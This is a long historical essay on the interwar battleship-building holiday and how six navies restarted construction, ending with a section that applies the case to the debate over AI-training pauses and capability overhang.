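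The heroes of the usual account are William Francis Gibbs, a naval architect who designed destroyers with the new machinery, and Rear Admiral Harold Bowen, who spread it through the fleet as head of the Bureau of Engineering from 1935 to 1939. Many senior officers resisted, as did the big private yards, which were used to building turbines under licence from the British firm Parsons. *Technological Revolutionist*, a wartime profile in Time, reported that many naval men now admitted Gibbs had been years ahead. Time also praised Bowen's "absolute fearlessness of superior rank".

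According to Pitrof's *Too Far on a Whim to Walk Back on a Hunch* (2020), this account depends almost entirely on Bowen's autobiography. Pitrof found in the navy's archives that the machinery did increase the range of American ships, but by less than Bowen had promised, and that it caused serious problems in production and training. The National Interest's *Naval History's Hidden Lesson* (2024), a review of Pitrof's later book, puts the gain at about two-thirds of the forecast. Unlike power stations and merchant ships, which run at steady loads, warships speed up suddenly, and in wartime their captains keep spare boilers lit in case of damage, which uses more fuel.

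Bowen kept putting the system into new classes before he had results from the ships that already had it, and he wanted steam at 1,200 pounds per square inch for new battleships. The General Board held hearings in late 1938, concluded that the navy had "gone too far on a whim to walk back on a hunch", and let him continue.

The system also created a new bottleneck. A University of Maryland thesis, *Adapting to Innovation*, found that high-pressure turbines needed a complicated chain of suppliers, and that the navy's neglect of this chain after 1938 severely delayed destroyer production during the war. Pitrof's work and this thesis usefully correct the heroic version, but their case is strongest for destroyers, and they do not show that late engines delayed any battleship. In the battleships, the new machinery provided considerably more power in the same space.

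Britain had given up on the system after one trial ship, while the United States installed it throughout its fleet without waiting for a proper test. Either navy could have built a few more trial ships during the halt, since the treaties allowed new destroyers.

### North Carolina

Planning for the American ships began in 1935. The designers produced 35 sketches, according to Naval Gazing's *The North Carolina Class* (2019). Earlier American battleships had been limited to 21 knots, but the navy now wanted a ship fast enough to deal with Japan's rebuilt Kongō class. It nearly settled on a 27-knot ship with twelve 14-inch guns in four-gun turrets, but the General Board then preferred a 30-knot ship with fewer guns. Admiral Joseph Reeves persuaded the acting navy secretary to return to something close to the slower design.

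The biggest change to North Carolina's design, from twelve 14-inch guns to nine 16-inch ones, came in November 1937, according to Naval Gazing, after the Brooklyn yard had laid her keel on 27 October. In Britain a smaller change, from a four-gun turret to a two-gun one, had caused a nine-month delay. The American change apparently caused little delay, and Naval Gazing could not explain why.

The navy was able to switch from 14-inch to 16-inch guns probably partly because the designers had planned for it, making the three-gun 16-inch turret fit the same space as the four-gun 14-inch one. The navy also had its own gun factory in Washington, which it had kept open despite cutting the staff in 1922, so it did not have to wait its turn at a single private firm. But the change left the ship unbalanced, since the designers had meant her armour to stop 14-inch shells.

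On trials in 1941 both ships vibrated so badly above 23 knots that the instruments for aiming the guns at the stern were almost useless. The inner propeller shafts ran through two large fins under the stern, an arrangement new to American battleships, and the propellers shook the hull at its natural frequency. Engineers tried one set of propellers after another, and North Carolina went in and out of New York so often that people called her the "Showboat". New propellers and extra bracing eventually solved the problem.

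The vibration came from a new type of stern, so practice with the old type would not have prevented it. By the time trials revealed the problem, American yards were already building the next two classes, and the navy feared that those ships would vibrate too, but they vibrated much less. Britain had taken the same risk by using an untried turret in five ships, with worse results.

In November 1942 Washington sank the Japanese battleship Kirishima off Guadalcanal. Kirishima belonged to the Kongō class, whose speed had prompted Washington's design.

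### Yamato

Japan had only about a ninth of America's industrial output, so its navy decided to build fewer but stronger battleships. From 1934 to 1936 its designers produced 24 plans for what became the Yamato class. The final design displaced 64,000 tons, almost twice the old treaty limit, and carried nine 18.1-inch guns. Each gun could fire a 3,220-pound shell up to 26 miles, and each turret weighed more than a destroyer of the time.

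Most of the early plans for Yamato combined diesel engines with steam turbines to save fuel. The Japanese navy dropped the diesels in early 1937 because similar engines already in use in a submarine tender, Taigei, had a basic design fault and needed constant repair. Yamato's engines would have been extremely hard to replace because they would have sat under an armoured deck 8 inches thick.

No existing Japanese yard could build ships of this size without alterations. At Kure the navy deepened the building dock and strengthened the crane above it. Mitsubishi, which built the second ship, Musashi, at Nagasaki, reinforced its slipway and cut into the hillside to make room. The guns and turrets came from Kure and were so heavy that the navy built a special ship, Kashino, to carry them to Nagasaki. Workers hid Musashi behind enormous rope curtains. The secrecy worked so well that in July 1945,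 after American aircraft had sunk both ships, American intelligence still listed their guns as 16-inch.

Yamato's armour also required a new method. Makers usually hardened the face of thick plates by baking carbon into the surface for weeks before the final heat treatment. For its heaviest plates, up to 26 inches thick on the turret fronts, Japan skipped the carbon stage and hardened the face by heating and rapid cooling alone, which saved time and money.

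The Kure naval arsenal laid Yamato's keel on 4 November 1937 and finished her 49 months later, nine days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Kure also made armour, guns and turrets, and had rebuilt old battleships during the building holiday. Japan's heavy industry therefore had more continuous work on battleships than Britain's private firms did. Its designers, however, had recently had to learn from failures of stability and hull strength in smaller ships.

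Yamato's worst known fault was in her side protection. In December 1943 a torpedo from the American submarine Skate pushed in the joint between the upper and lower side armour, and about 3,000 tons of water entered the ship. Her turrets are harder to judge because she fired their guns at enemy ships in only one battle.

### France and Italy choose to wait

France laid down the battleship Béarn, later converted into a carrier, in January 1914 and did not lay down another capital ship until December 1932. Italy had a similar gap, from June 1915 to October 1934. The Washington treaty prevented them from starting capital ships for only about five of those nineteen years, since it allowed each country to begin 35,000 tons in 1927 and another 35,000 in 1929. War and lack of money explain the gap before 1922, and after 1927 both governments preferred to spend on cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

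France and Italy began building battleships again after Germany laid down Deutschland, a small, long-range armoured ship with six 11-inch guns, in 1929. France replied with Dunkerque, which was fast enough to catch Deutschland and carried eight 13-inch guns in two four-gun turrets, both forward. Italy then ordered two much larger battleships, Littorio and Vittorio Veneto, and France answered with Richelieu in 1935.

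The French navy's building dock at Brest was too short for the new ships, so the navy built Dunkerque without the front of her bow and added it after floating her out. For Richelieu, it had to attach a much longer section of the bow and a section of the stern. The method was awkward, but it worked and cost much less than a new dock.

Dunkerque took 52 months to commission. Her smaller guns, in complicated four-gun turrets that could fire at both ships and aircraft, often jammed. At Dakar in September 1940, explosions in the barrels wrecked several of Richelieu's 15-inch guns, and the French traced the cause to weak shell bases. She had left Brest three months earlier to escape the German advance, before she was properly finished or tested, so a prolonged firing trial would have been difficult. As with Nelson's light shells, however, the navy could have found this fault on a firing range without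 a ship.

Italy kept its heavy industry in practice by rebuilding old battleships. Starting in 1933, it gave two of them new engines and longer hulls, and bored out their 12-inch guns to 12.6 inches. The treaty allowed the larger bore under an exception for France and Italy.

Littorio still took 66 months to build, the longest of any first ship in this comparison. Design changes and a shortage of armour plate contributed to the delay. She displaced more than 41,000 tons, about 18% over the limit Italy had accepted. Her 15-inch guns fired at very high velocity, which wore out the barrels quickly. Their shells scattered widely, mainly because the makers did not produce shells and charges to a consistent standard.

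### Was Bismarck an old design?

The Treaty of Versailles left Germany with a few obsolete battleships and allowed it to replace them with ships of no more than 10,000 tons. Germany laid down its last capital ship before the gap, the battlecruiser Ersatz Yorck, in July 1916, and the first of the replacements, Deutschland, less than thirteen years later. Deutschland would have counted as a capital ship under the Washington treaty because her guns were larger than 8 inches. If she is not counted, the gap lasted almost nineteen years, until Germany laid down the battleship Gneisenau in May 1935.

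Gneisenau and her sister Scharnhorst had 11-inch guns. Germany wanted 15-inch guns but would have had to wait for them, and it already had a three-gun 11-inch turret from the Deutschland class. Heavy guns were the bottleneck, as in Britain, but Germany avoided the delay by accepting a weaker ship. The navy commissioned Gneisenau after only 36 months of building. Her high-pressure boilers were unreliable, and her bow took in so much water that the navy soon rebuilt it.

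Bismarck, laid down in July 1936, was the first with 15-inch guns. People often say she was an enlarged copy of Baden, a battleship from 1916, because German designers had lost their experience and had to start from the last ship they knew. The two ships do resemble each other. Both had eight 15-inch guns in four two-gun turrets, three propellers, and a thick armoured deck low in the hull, with edges that sloped down to meet the side armour. British and American designers had by then moved the main deck armour higher.

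But ignorance probably does not explain the old layout, because the first ships after the gap did not use it, even though their designers had the least experience. Deutschland had diesel engines, two propellers and three-gun turrets, and Gneisenau also had three-gun turrets. Germany had built or begun five ships with three-gun turrets before it returned to two-gun turrets for Bismarck. Its gunnery officers preferred four turrets because they could fire in quick alternating groups, and because one hit would disable fewer guns. Bismarck was also almost 50% heavier than Baden and about nine knots faster, with completely different machinery.

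The low deck was probably also deliberate. German officers expected to fight in the North Sea, often in poor visibility and at fairly short range, where shells would hit the ship's side rather than fall steeply onto the deck. The design made her vital parts hard for shells to reach in a close fight but left more of the ship above the armour.

The gap may still have influenced this choice. German battleships had last been in action in late 1917, and the navy's officers had few chances afterwards to find out whether their ideas were out of date. Britain had captured Baden and tested her armour in 1921 by firing shells at her. Germany had lost its modern battleships and could not do the same. So it is reasonable to say that Bismarck reflected some old ideas about battle, but not that her designers could only copy an old ship.

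Bismarck's three propellers were a more practical weakness. On trials in the Baltic, her crew found that they could hardly steer her with the propellers alone. In May 1941 a British torpedo jammed her rudders, and she could not escape the ships that sank her the next morning. German warships also tended to have weak sterns. Torpedoes nearly tore the sterns off two other large ships, and Bismarck's wreck is missing part of hers. Bailey, in a review of *Warship Builders*, notes that American and German yards both adopted welding widely before 1939, but that it was far more successful in America. Poor welding may have contributed to the weak sterns, though the design was probably also at fault.

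### Six navies compared

The table counts cancelled and converted ships, since a yard gained experience by starting them. Months run from laying the keel to commissioning.

| Navy | Last begun before the gap | First begun after it | Years between | Months to build | Main bottleneck | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Nelson and Rodney, 1922 | King George V, 1937 | 14 | 45 | Turrets and armour | Jamming turrets, low bow |
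| United States | Battlecruiser Ranger, 1921 | North Carolina, 1937 | 16 | 41 | Armour, though makers expanded in time | Vibration, armour too thin for 16-inch shells |
| Japan | Takao, 1921 | Yamato, 1937 | 16 | 49 | Docks and cranes for outsize parts | Weak joint in side armour |
| France | Béarn, 1914 | Dunkerque, 1932 | 19 | 52 | Money, short dock | Jamming secondary turrets |
| Italy | Francesco Morosini, 1915 | Littorio, 1934 | 19 | 66 | Armour | Inaccurate guns, rapid barrel wear |
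| Germany, armoured ship | Ersatz Yorck, 1916 | Deutschland, 1929 | 13 | 50 | Money and politics | Weak stern |
| Germany, battleship | Ersatz Yorck, 1916 | Gneisenau, 1935 | 19 | 36 | Heavy guns | Wet bow, unreliable boilers |

A longer gap did not reliably mean a slower restart. The quickest and the slowest ships in the table both followed gaps of about nineteen years. Germany took fourteen months longer to build Deutschland than Gneisenau, a ship about three times as large. In 1929 the German parliament was bitterly divided over whether to pay for Deutschland, while in 1935 Hitler's government was rearming as fast as it could. Gneisenau also benefited from the practice gained on the Deutschland class.

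The order changes when the ships are ranked by displacement divided by building time. Yamato comes first at about 1,300 tons a month, followed by King George V, North Carolina and Gneisenau at between 820 and 890, Littorio at 630 and Dunkerque at 510. Japan had built Mutsu at about 800 tons a month before the halt, so it built considerably faster after sixteen years without a new battleship, even though it needed new docks, guns and armour methods. The United States took 44 months to build West Virginia, the last battleship it finished before the gap, and slightly less to build North Carolina. Only Britain clearly built more slowly than before, but the comparison is with Queen Elizabeth, which the navy hurried into service in wartime.

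These dates are only a rough guide to when work began and ended. Yards often made parts of a ship before laying the keel. The hull department at Brooklyn had done 17.6% of its work on the cruiser Brooklyn five weeks before her keel ceremony. Germany had begun Gneisenau as a smaller ship in 1934 and then started again. Navies also commissioned some ships before they were ready to fight, as Britain did with Prince of Wales and France with Richelieu.

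Drent reports that Heinrich estimated the cost per ton at about $780 for Yamato, $790 for King George V, $1,100 for Bismarck and $2,200 for North Carolina. America paid almost three times as much per ton as Britain for a ship that took about as long to build. Higher American wages must explain part of this, and exchange rates make such comparisons unreliable. Bailey regrets that Heinrich does not explain the difference. Lost skill is a poor explanation, because Japan and Britain had gaps in battleship building of similar length and built much more cheaply.

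Most of the faults came from new features, such as North Carolina's stern or the four-gun turrets in Britain and France. Others came from poor quality control or from old preferences that nobody had tested. They do not look like the result of builders simply forgetting how to build battleships. The best evidence of lost skill outside Britain is the American armour plates that failed in 1941. Their makers were trying to produce a known kind of product and at first could not do it well enough. The US Navy prevented serious delays by starting experiments early and paying for plenty of new plant.

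Ownership also made a difference. Bailey notes that the American and Japanese navies relied heavily on government yards, while the British and German navies had most of their ships built in private ones. The state gun factories at Washington and Kure stayed open through the halt, and neither country seems to have waited long for turrets. Britain depended on one private company for its turrets. But state ownership was not enough when there was no work. The idle armour plant at South Charleston kept its very large press but not the people who knew how to use it.

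Heinrich's main argument is that federal spending in the 1930s, rather than a sudden conversion of private industry after 1940, prepared American yards for the war. Bassoli (2022), reviewing Heinrich's book for the Naval War College, finds this convincing, and the workforce figures from Brooklyn support it. The yards had been hiring and training workers for four years before the first battleship keel was laid. They still needed new plant, however. Getway, in another review of the book, writes that the orders of 1939 and 1940 strained the yards so much that the navy began paying directly to improve private ones. Barrett (2005), in *An Analysis of the Causal Factors Behind the United States Navy's Warship-Building Programs*, reports that the American navy had 343 warships in commission and 344 under construction when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

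## How much of the loss was the treaty's doing

The United States and Japan observed the same ban on new battleships as Britain and had less trouble starting again, so the treaty cannot be the only cause of Britain's shortage of turrets and armour. Historians have argued about the other causes since the 1940s, and for a long time they wrote mostly about politicians and admirals rather than factories.

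### Sixty years of argument

Winston Churchill began the argument with *The Gathering Storm* (1948), the first volume of his history of the Second World War. He blamed the failure to prepare on the "unwisdom, carelessness, and good nature" of the English-speaking peoples, and above all on the British governments of the 1930s, which had kept him out of office. Miller also points out that between 1933 and 1936, when his criticism might have helped, Churchill said very little about how war supply was organised.

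Stephen Roskill, a former naval officer, published the standard history of interwar naval policy in two volumes, in 1968 and 1976. He described the Admiralty's quarrels with the Cabinet and the Treasury in detail but hardly mentioned the private firms. G. A. H. Gordon's *British Sea Power and Procurement Between the Wars* (1988) examined how the navy obtained its ships and weapons, and described a decline.

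Other historians then challenged the idea of decline. In 1996 John Ferris argued that Britain still had the largest and most modern fleet in the 1920s and lost its lead only in the 1930s. He also thought Britain's naval industry was bound to be too big for the threats of the 1920s. Keeping all of it busy would have meant ordering far more ships than the country needed.

David Edgerton argued in *Warfare State* (2005) that Britain never really disarmed. By his count, it launched a million tons of warships between 1928 and 1941, more than any other country. He wrote in *The British military-industrial complex in history* (2008) that the arms industry employed at least 84,000 people before rearmament, about 20,000 of them at Vickers.

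These figures cover everything from rifles to aircraft. In the same article, Edgerton writes that the most important firms in warship building were the specialised makers of armour, guns and mountings, rather than the shipyards. Makers of armour and heavy mountings lost a far larger share of their work than the arms industry as a whole, so the industry could have been strong overall even if its naval part was very weak.

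Maiolo (*Did the Royal Navy Decline between the Two World Wars?*, 2014) likewise calls British naval decline a "persistent myth" and points to the Admiralty's efforts to hold back other navies. But a navy can keep its lead while its suppliers go out of business, as long as its rivals aren't building either. Much of the disagreement arises because one side looks at the fleet and the other at the firms that would have to build the next one.

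Miller studies the firms and the government's supply planners together. He accepts that the treaty was a disaster for the naval arms industry, but he blames the Cabinet for much of the shortage after 1936.

### Tonnage with and without the treaties

British warship launches fell from 135,000 tons a year before the First World War to less than 20,000 after it. Miller elsewhere gives an interwar average of 28,000 tons, but the fall is very large even by that figure.

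The years just before the war make a poor baseline because Britain was then in a naval arms race with Germany. From 1899 to 1908, output averaged 82,000 tons a year. Nearly half of the fall therefore only returned output to its level before the race, which would probably have happened without any treaty.

The ships that the treaties stopped explain less of the remaining fall than one might expect. The four battlecruisers that Britain cancelled would have displaced about 194,000 tons in total, while Nelson and Rodney, which replaced them, together displaced about 67,000. The London treaty then ruled out ten more ships of up to 35,000 tons each. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates that spread these extra ships evenly over sixteen years.

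| Period | Naval tons launched a year |
|---|---|
| 1899–1908 | 82,000 |
| Five years before the First World War | 135,000 |
| 1920–1936 | Under 20,000 |
| 1920–1936, with the four battlecruisers instead of Nelson and Rodney | About 27,000 |
| 1920–1936, with ten replacement battleships as well | About 49,000 |

Even if the yards had built all of these ships, they would have launched only about 60% of the tonnage they launched in 1899–1908. Britain almost certainly would not have ordered all ten replacements during the Depression.

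Tonnage, however, is a poor measure of the work that turret and armour makers lost. The four battlecruisers would have needed twelve turrets for 16-inch guns. Nelson and Rodney needed six, and then Britain ordered no turrets for a new battleship until the King George V class. The treaties halved these makers' work in the 1920s and took away nearly all of it for the next ten years. But they had already lost work before the treaties. John Brown's armour sales, for example, collapsed during the First World War. Corker complains that historians tend to study the arms industry before 1914 and after 1918 separately, which makes a fall like this easy to overlook.

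The treaty also hurt some regions much more than others. Clyde firms had orders for three of the four battlecruisers, about 145,000 tons. Paxton (2017), in *An examination of the decline of shipbuilding on the North-East Coast*, finds that yards in the west of Scotland completed only about 80,000 tons for the Admiralty from 1922 to 1931. The three ships would have almost tripled that total. Yards on the north-east coast completed about 120,000 tons, and one ship, Nelson, made up more than a quarter of it.

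By the same averages, Britain launched only about 300,000 tons of warships between 1920 and 1936, so at least 700,000 of Edgerton's million tons must date from the years of rearmament and war. That is nearly 120,000 tons a year, not far below the rate before 1914. The figures come from different sources and may not match exactly, but they suggest that hull building recovered quickly once there were orders.

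### The slump and the Treasury

British shipbuilding was in trouble before the Washington conference. Paxton argues that its decline began before the First World War and grew worse afterwards. Almost thirty new firms had entered the industry since 1914, and at the wartime peak, naval orders made up about 40% of its work. Before the war, foreign owners had bought about a quarter of the ships British yards sold, but by 1923 countries such as Japan, Sweden and the United States had expanded their own yards, and Britain's share of world output had fallen by a third.

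The slump explains the empty slipways and engine shops well, but not the idle armour works and turret pits. It could harm those only indirectly, because a firm losing money on cargo ships was less able to pay for the upkeep of an armour shop.

The navy's budget was also going to fall. In August 1921, three months before the conference, the Cabinet appointed a committee under Sir Eric Geddes to find savings across the government. According to Paxton, Geddes proposed cutting the navy's estimates from £82.5 million to £60 million and expected any savings from the conference to come on top of that. A review led by Churchill raised the figure to £61.9 million. The navy spent £56.2 million in 1922–23, so most of the reduction would probably have come without a treaty.

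A smaller share of the remaining budget went on ships. Building, repairs and maintenance fell from half of the navy's estimates in 1913–14 to 28% in 1922–23, while the share for pensions rose from 6% to 16%. Britain also had to maintain more naval bases around the world than any other power. *The British Navy Between the Wars* (Goldrick, 2011) argues that this left Britain less money for modernisation than the American navy had. The United States spent over 50% more than Britain on renewing its old battleships, although both navies had the same number of them and the same treaty limits.

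Cruisers are the best test of what the Treasury did on its own, because the Washington treaty limited their size but not their number. In 1924 the Admiralty calculated that it needed at least 70, which meant building 46 new ones within ten years. The Treasury estimated that this would raise naval spending by almost half by 1928, from £55 million.

Churchill, by then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, that there was little prospect of war with a major naval power for twenty years. All but one member of the Cabinet supported him, and several senior naval officers threatened to resign. The government compromised on seven cruisers over two years. By Paxton's figures, the revised programme cut planned spending on new ships in 1928–29 from £24.4 million to £11.6 million. The Treasury had taken away a great deal of work that the treaty allowed, though more cruisers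 would not have provided work for the makers of 16-inch turrets.

The Ten Year Rule made it easier to refuse such requests. Paxton cites the historian George Peden's view that the rule persuaded the armed services to accept smaller budgets. But if it had been the main obstacle, building should have picked up soon after the government dropped it in 1932. Instead, only planning picked up, and building did not follow for several years.

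The armour works had very little to do even before the American stock market crashed, so the Depression did not empty them. It did lead to further cuts in smaller ships. The Treasury proposed reducing the building programme for 1930–33 from £36.8 million to £31 million by dropping two cruisers, five destroyers and six sloops (small escort ships). The Admiralty treated the fleet sizes agreed at London as the minimum it should have, while the Chancellor insisted they were the maximum.

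However, the treaty probably made it easier for the Treasury to impose the later cuts. In 1920 the government had promised Parliament that the navy would be as strong as any other. As long as the United States kept building battleships, the Admiralty could use this promise to demand new ones. The treaty fixed the size of both battle fleets, which removed the Admiralty's best argument. Miller sees this as an important shift of power from the Admiralty to the Treasury.

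### If there had been no treaty

Without the treaty, Britain might have finished the four battlecruisers it ordered in October 1921. Based on Miller's estimate of building times, they would have kept Beardmore, John Brown, Fairfield and Swan Hunter busy until about 1925. John Brown's armour order would have lasted until late 1923.

Nelson and Rodney kept two other yards at work until 1927. So the treaty roughly halved the work and delayed the rest. Without it, the armour makers' good years in the mid-1920s would have come earlier. With or without a treaty, they would have needed new orders by 1927.

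The age of the fleet suggests that those orders would not have come. Most of the larger ships dated from the war, so if each served for twenty years, the navy would not have needed to start replacing them until about 1932. On this view, the industry lost only two ships to the Washington treaty, which took away four and allowed two, and the London treaty caused most of the harm.

This is a good argument, but it assumes that ships become obsolete only through age. In November 1920 Walter Long, the First Lord of the Admiralty, warned the Cabinet that by 1925 the United States would have twelve capital ships of more than 40,000 tons and Japan at least eight, rising to sixteen by 1928. Britain had 36 capital ships, but the largest, Hood, was only about as big as these. If the Americans and Japanese had finished their programmes, most of the British fleet would have been outclassed while still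 young. Britain could safely let its fleet age in the 1920s because the treaty had stopped its rivals' new ships.

Britain could hardly have paid to match them. By Miller's figures, its public debt in 1919 was about three times America's as a share of the economy. The United States could afford a race but did not necessarily want one. Even so, in 1929 President Hoover said the United States would begin a naval programme costing more than £240 million if the next talks failed. That was over four times what the British navy spent in a year. He was probably trying to get an agreement rather than a bigger fleet, but the British Treasury had to take the sum seriously.

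An unlimited race would most likely have filled the armour shops and turret pits for a few years, until a Chancellor refused to keep paying for it. The firms would then have faced a similar collapse in orders, with even more plant to maintain. They might still have been better off in 1936, because their machines would have been newer and their workers would have had more recent practice. That would have depended on how long the race lasted, which nobody can know.

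Beatty's idea of building slowly instead of stopping was more realistic. At £7.5 million each, the price of a King George V, one battleship every two years would have cost about £3.75 million a year, or 7% of the navy's budget in the mid-1920s. Each ship would have needed about 10,000 tons of armour, or roughly 5,000 tons a year. That was barely enough work for John Brown's armour works alone, and Britain had five armour makers. Slow building could have kept one good team in practice, and perhaps one group of turret makers, but Ferris is probably right that the industry was too large for most of it to be saved.

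The British delegation did not make this its main demand at Washington. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Britain and Japan welcomed the building holiday but objected to the proposed ratio between the fleets and to giving up particular ships.

### The years after 1932

The treaties banned new battleships but did not stop a government from paying for armour furnaces or turret pits. This is the strongest part of Miller's case against the Cabinet. He accepts that money and politics left ministers little room to act until 1934, but argues that by 1935 they had good advice and no good excuse for inaction. Instead of following the advice, they set up a new committee, which repeated earlier investigations.

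The government's advisers had also recommended "educational orders", small orders that would teach civilian firms to make weapons. The Cabinet did not remove the obstacles to them until March 1938, about three years later.

Miller believes that a modest increase in spending between 1925 and 1935 would have eased the later shortages. He gives no figure but concedes that the increase might have cost as much as the navy later lost through the shipbuilders' price fixing. He also admits that educational orders could not easily have solved the navy's worst bottlenecks, where it already depended on experienced firms. New plant would have helped more, but its workers would have had few thick plates or heavy turrets to practise on until Britain ordered battleships again.

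Still, the battleship ban cannot explain all of the shortages. By 1939 Britain did not have enough gun mountings even for its cruisers, which it had kept building throughout the ban. The Admiralty wanted seven two-gun turrets on each Fiji-class ship but had to accept four three-gun turrets. The treaty helped leave Britain with a single maker of large turrets, but ministers could have paid for more pits in the almost four years between the planners' report of March 1933 and the end of the ban.

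## The battleship holiday in the debate on pausing AI, 2023–2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. One objection was that a pause could create an overhang, in which chips and algorithms keep improving and AI capabilities jump when training resumes. Late that year, people in an online discussion about whether an overhang had ever occurred with another technology brought up the Washington treaty.

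### Looking for overhang in other technologies

The researcher who started the discussion imagined a five-year worldwide ban on all progress in AI capabilities that then ends completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so companies can afterwards train new systems with far more computing power than before, and capabilities climb steeply until they rejoin the old trend. This could be worse than steady growth, because safety researchers would have less time to work with each new generation of systems and society would have less time to get used to it.

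He went through several hundred graphs of the cost, output or performance of past technologies, looking for a steady trend, a halt with an outside cause, and then a burst of growth driven by better inputs. The closest match he found was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little until 1963, when a jet-powered car first took it. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft while car racing stood still. The record then rose very fast for two years, but it never quite reached the old trend and soon stalled again.

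Other possible examples of overhang were weaker. The capacity of optical cables paused and then caught up, but for a technical reason, because the next generation needed three improvements at once. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, so thirteen years of progress in manufacturing had probably not made alcohol suddenly cheap. He concluded that overhang was possible after an AI pause but should not be expected by default.

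He suggested several reasons why it is rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with lasting restrictions. Investors and students move to other fields, and the people return more slowly than the money. An input may also stop improving if most of the demand for it came from the paused technology.

He had not considered the Washington treaty, but it fits these explanations well. The powers extended the halt in 1930 and kept limits on size and guns after it ended. Sheffield's metallurgists moved to stainless steel. Armour had almost no other buyers, so its makers had little reason to improve it. The main difference from most bans is that the holiday ended on the agreed date, after Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

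### Eight times as many carriers

One commenter thought the treaty was the missing example. By his count, the American navy gained 10 new battleships in the Second World War and 141 aircraft carriers. Most of the carriers were small escort carriers, each of which he counted as 30% of a full-sized fleet carrier. On this measure the navy had 7.3 carriers when it entered the war and 61.2 by 1945, or 8.4 times as many. The 1945 figure seems to include only the new ships, so the ratio compares wartime building with the pre-war fleet.

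His explanation was that aircraft had improved greatly while navies built few ships, and that the war released this potential all at once. He thought the growth surprised Japan, and that Japan would never have attacked if the United States had been building carriers steadily.

The researcher checked this against a dataset of many navies' total tonnage from 1865 to 2011, which seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. He then talked to Bean, who writes Naval Gazing, and decided he could not trust the data. The figures mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with those in reserve. They gave the wrong years for the last battleship to leave service and the first nuclear submarine to enter it, and in places they seemed wrong by a factor of ten. He could find no dataset for the period accurate even to within a factor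 of two.

The commenter replied that the carrier count was enough by itself. The disputed data also showed American tonnage rising 5.75 times between 1940 and 1945. Better data would not have settled the argument because, as the researcher pointed out, a navy's tonnage depends mostly on how much its government chooses to spend.

Bean thought the war was a simpler explanation for the carriers. Any war between the United States and Japan would have led to a lot of American shipbuilding. Carriers had become useful and were fairly quick to build, so the navy built them and cut back its battleship programme. He did not think it would have had more than thirty fleet carriers in 1945 without the treaties or the war. He also disputed that carriers beat everything else, since they sank only two battleships at sea and used a great many planes to do it. Battleships had also caught the British carrier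 Glorious, one of the 1920s conversions, within range of their guns.

The dates support Bean. The treaties allowed carriers but limited their total tonnage until the end of 1936. If stored-up potential had caused the growth, orders should have jumped in 1937. But in May 1938 Congress authorised only 40,000 tons of carriers, which became two ships, and it did not order a much larger fleet until 1940, when Europe was at war.

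Aircraft improved enormously during the holiday, as the commenter said, but navies adopted the improvements as they came, so there was little left to adopt when it ended. Japan, for example, rebuilt the carriers Akagi and Kaga in the 1930s because the new aircraft were too heavy for the ships' short take-off decks.

He also argued that overhang does not require a paused technology to catch up to where it would have been. It will always be behind, but it can still make an unusually large jump when work resumes. This is a fair point, and the jump is what matters for AI safety. But defining overhang this way also makes it easier to find, because almost any product that skips a generation will look much better than the last one.

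### Engines against armour

Battleships are a better test than carriers because the treaties stopped battleship construction. The table shows what happened to the main inputs during the halt.

| Input | Other customers during the halt | Condition when building resumed | Effect on the new battleships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines and boilers | Cruisers, destroyers, merchant ships | Much lighter for the same power | More weight left for armour and guns |
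| Aircraft | Air forces, aircraft carriers | Faster and heavier | A greater threat from the air |
| Welding | Cruisers, destroyers | Common, but not fully understood | Lighter hulls |
| Fire control | Cruisers | New firms could learn the work | Little known delay |
| Heavy guns | Almost none | Plant and skill both short in Britain | A slow start in Britain |
| Turret mountings | Some work on smaller mountings | One British maker | Late, and unreliable in battle |
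| Armour | Almost none | Few makers, one leading American expert in mill techniques | Delays in Britain and Italy, early failures in America |

Both predictions came true, but for different parts of the same ship. Inputs kept improving if they had other customers and mostly decayed if they did not. Trained teams followed the same pattern, with naval architects staying busy on cruisers while armour makers dispersed. The decayed inputs largely determined when a ship could join the fleet.

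The engines are the best evidence for overhang, but even they do not fit the researcher's account of a return to the old trend. Between Queen Elizabeth, designed in about 1912, and Hood, designed in 1916, horsepower per ton of machinery rose by about 7% a year. At that rate it would have reached about 120 by 1935, but the figure for King George V was 60. Two ships are weak evidence of a trend, and part of the early gain came from the switch to oil, which could happen only once. Still, the lighter engines of 1937 look more like the result of gradual work on other ships than of a sudden jump after the holiday ended.

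Speed increased more sharply. Earlier American battleships had been limited to 21 knots, while North Carolina could make about 27. Britain went from 23 knots in Nelson to 28 in King George V, but it had already designed a 32-knot battlecruiser in 1921 and given it up because of the treaty's size limit. Designers could achieve high speed before the halt, though it required a lot of tonnage, and lighter engines reduced that requirement.

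Japan built Yamato faster, in tons per month, than it had built Mutsu before the halt. This could be a sign of overhang, since cranes, docks and construction methods had improved. It could equally reflect the money and urgency the government put behind the ship, and here too the two effects are hard to separate.

### What an AI lab could keep in storage

Computer chips fall somewhere between engines and armour. AI is one of the largest markets for the graphics processors that most companies use, and the only market for Google's specialised AI chips. If a pause stopped companies from training new systems but let them keep running existing ones for their customers, chip makers would still have orders and a reason to improve their products. If it stopped both, progress in AI chips would probably slow. The size of any overhang would therefore depend a good deal on the terms of the pause.

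Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, but writes in a personal capacity, names ASML and TSMC as examples. Britain relied on Vickers-Armstrong for turrets in a similar way, and a long collapse in orders could do similar damage to the chip companies. But these companies also supply makers of phones and ordinary computers, while only navies bought battleship turrets.

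Algorithmic progress is harder to stop than chip production. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a leading company's computing power could catch up a little over two years after the leader paused. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. The estimate's uncertainty range is five to fourteen months per halving, so the project with a tenth of the computing power could take anywhere from about seventeen months to almost four years.

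Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, although AI systems that do research themselves might speed up progress. Either way, algorithms improve much faster than anything in shipbuilding did. The weight of battleship engines per horsepower took nearly twenty years to fall by 43%, and better design could not have let a navy build a battleship with a tenth of the armour.

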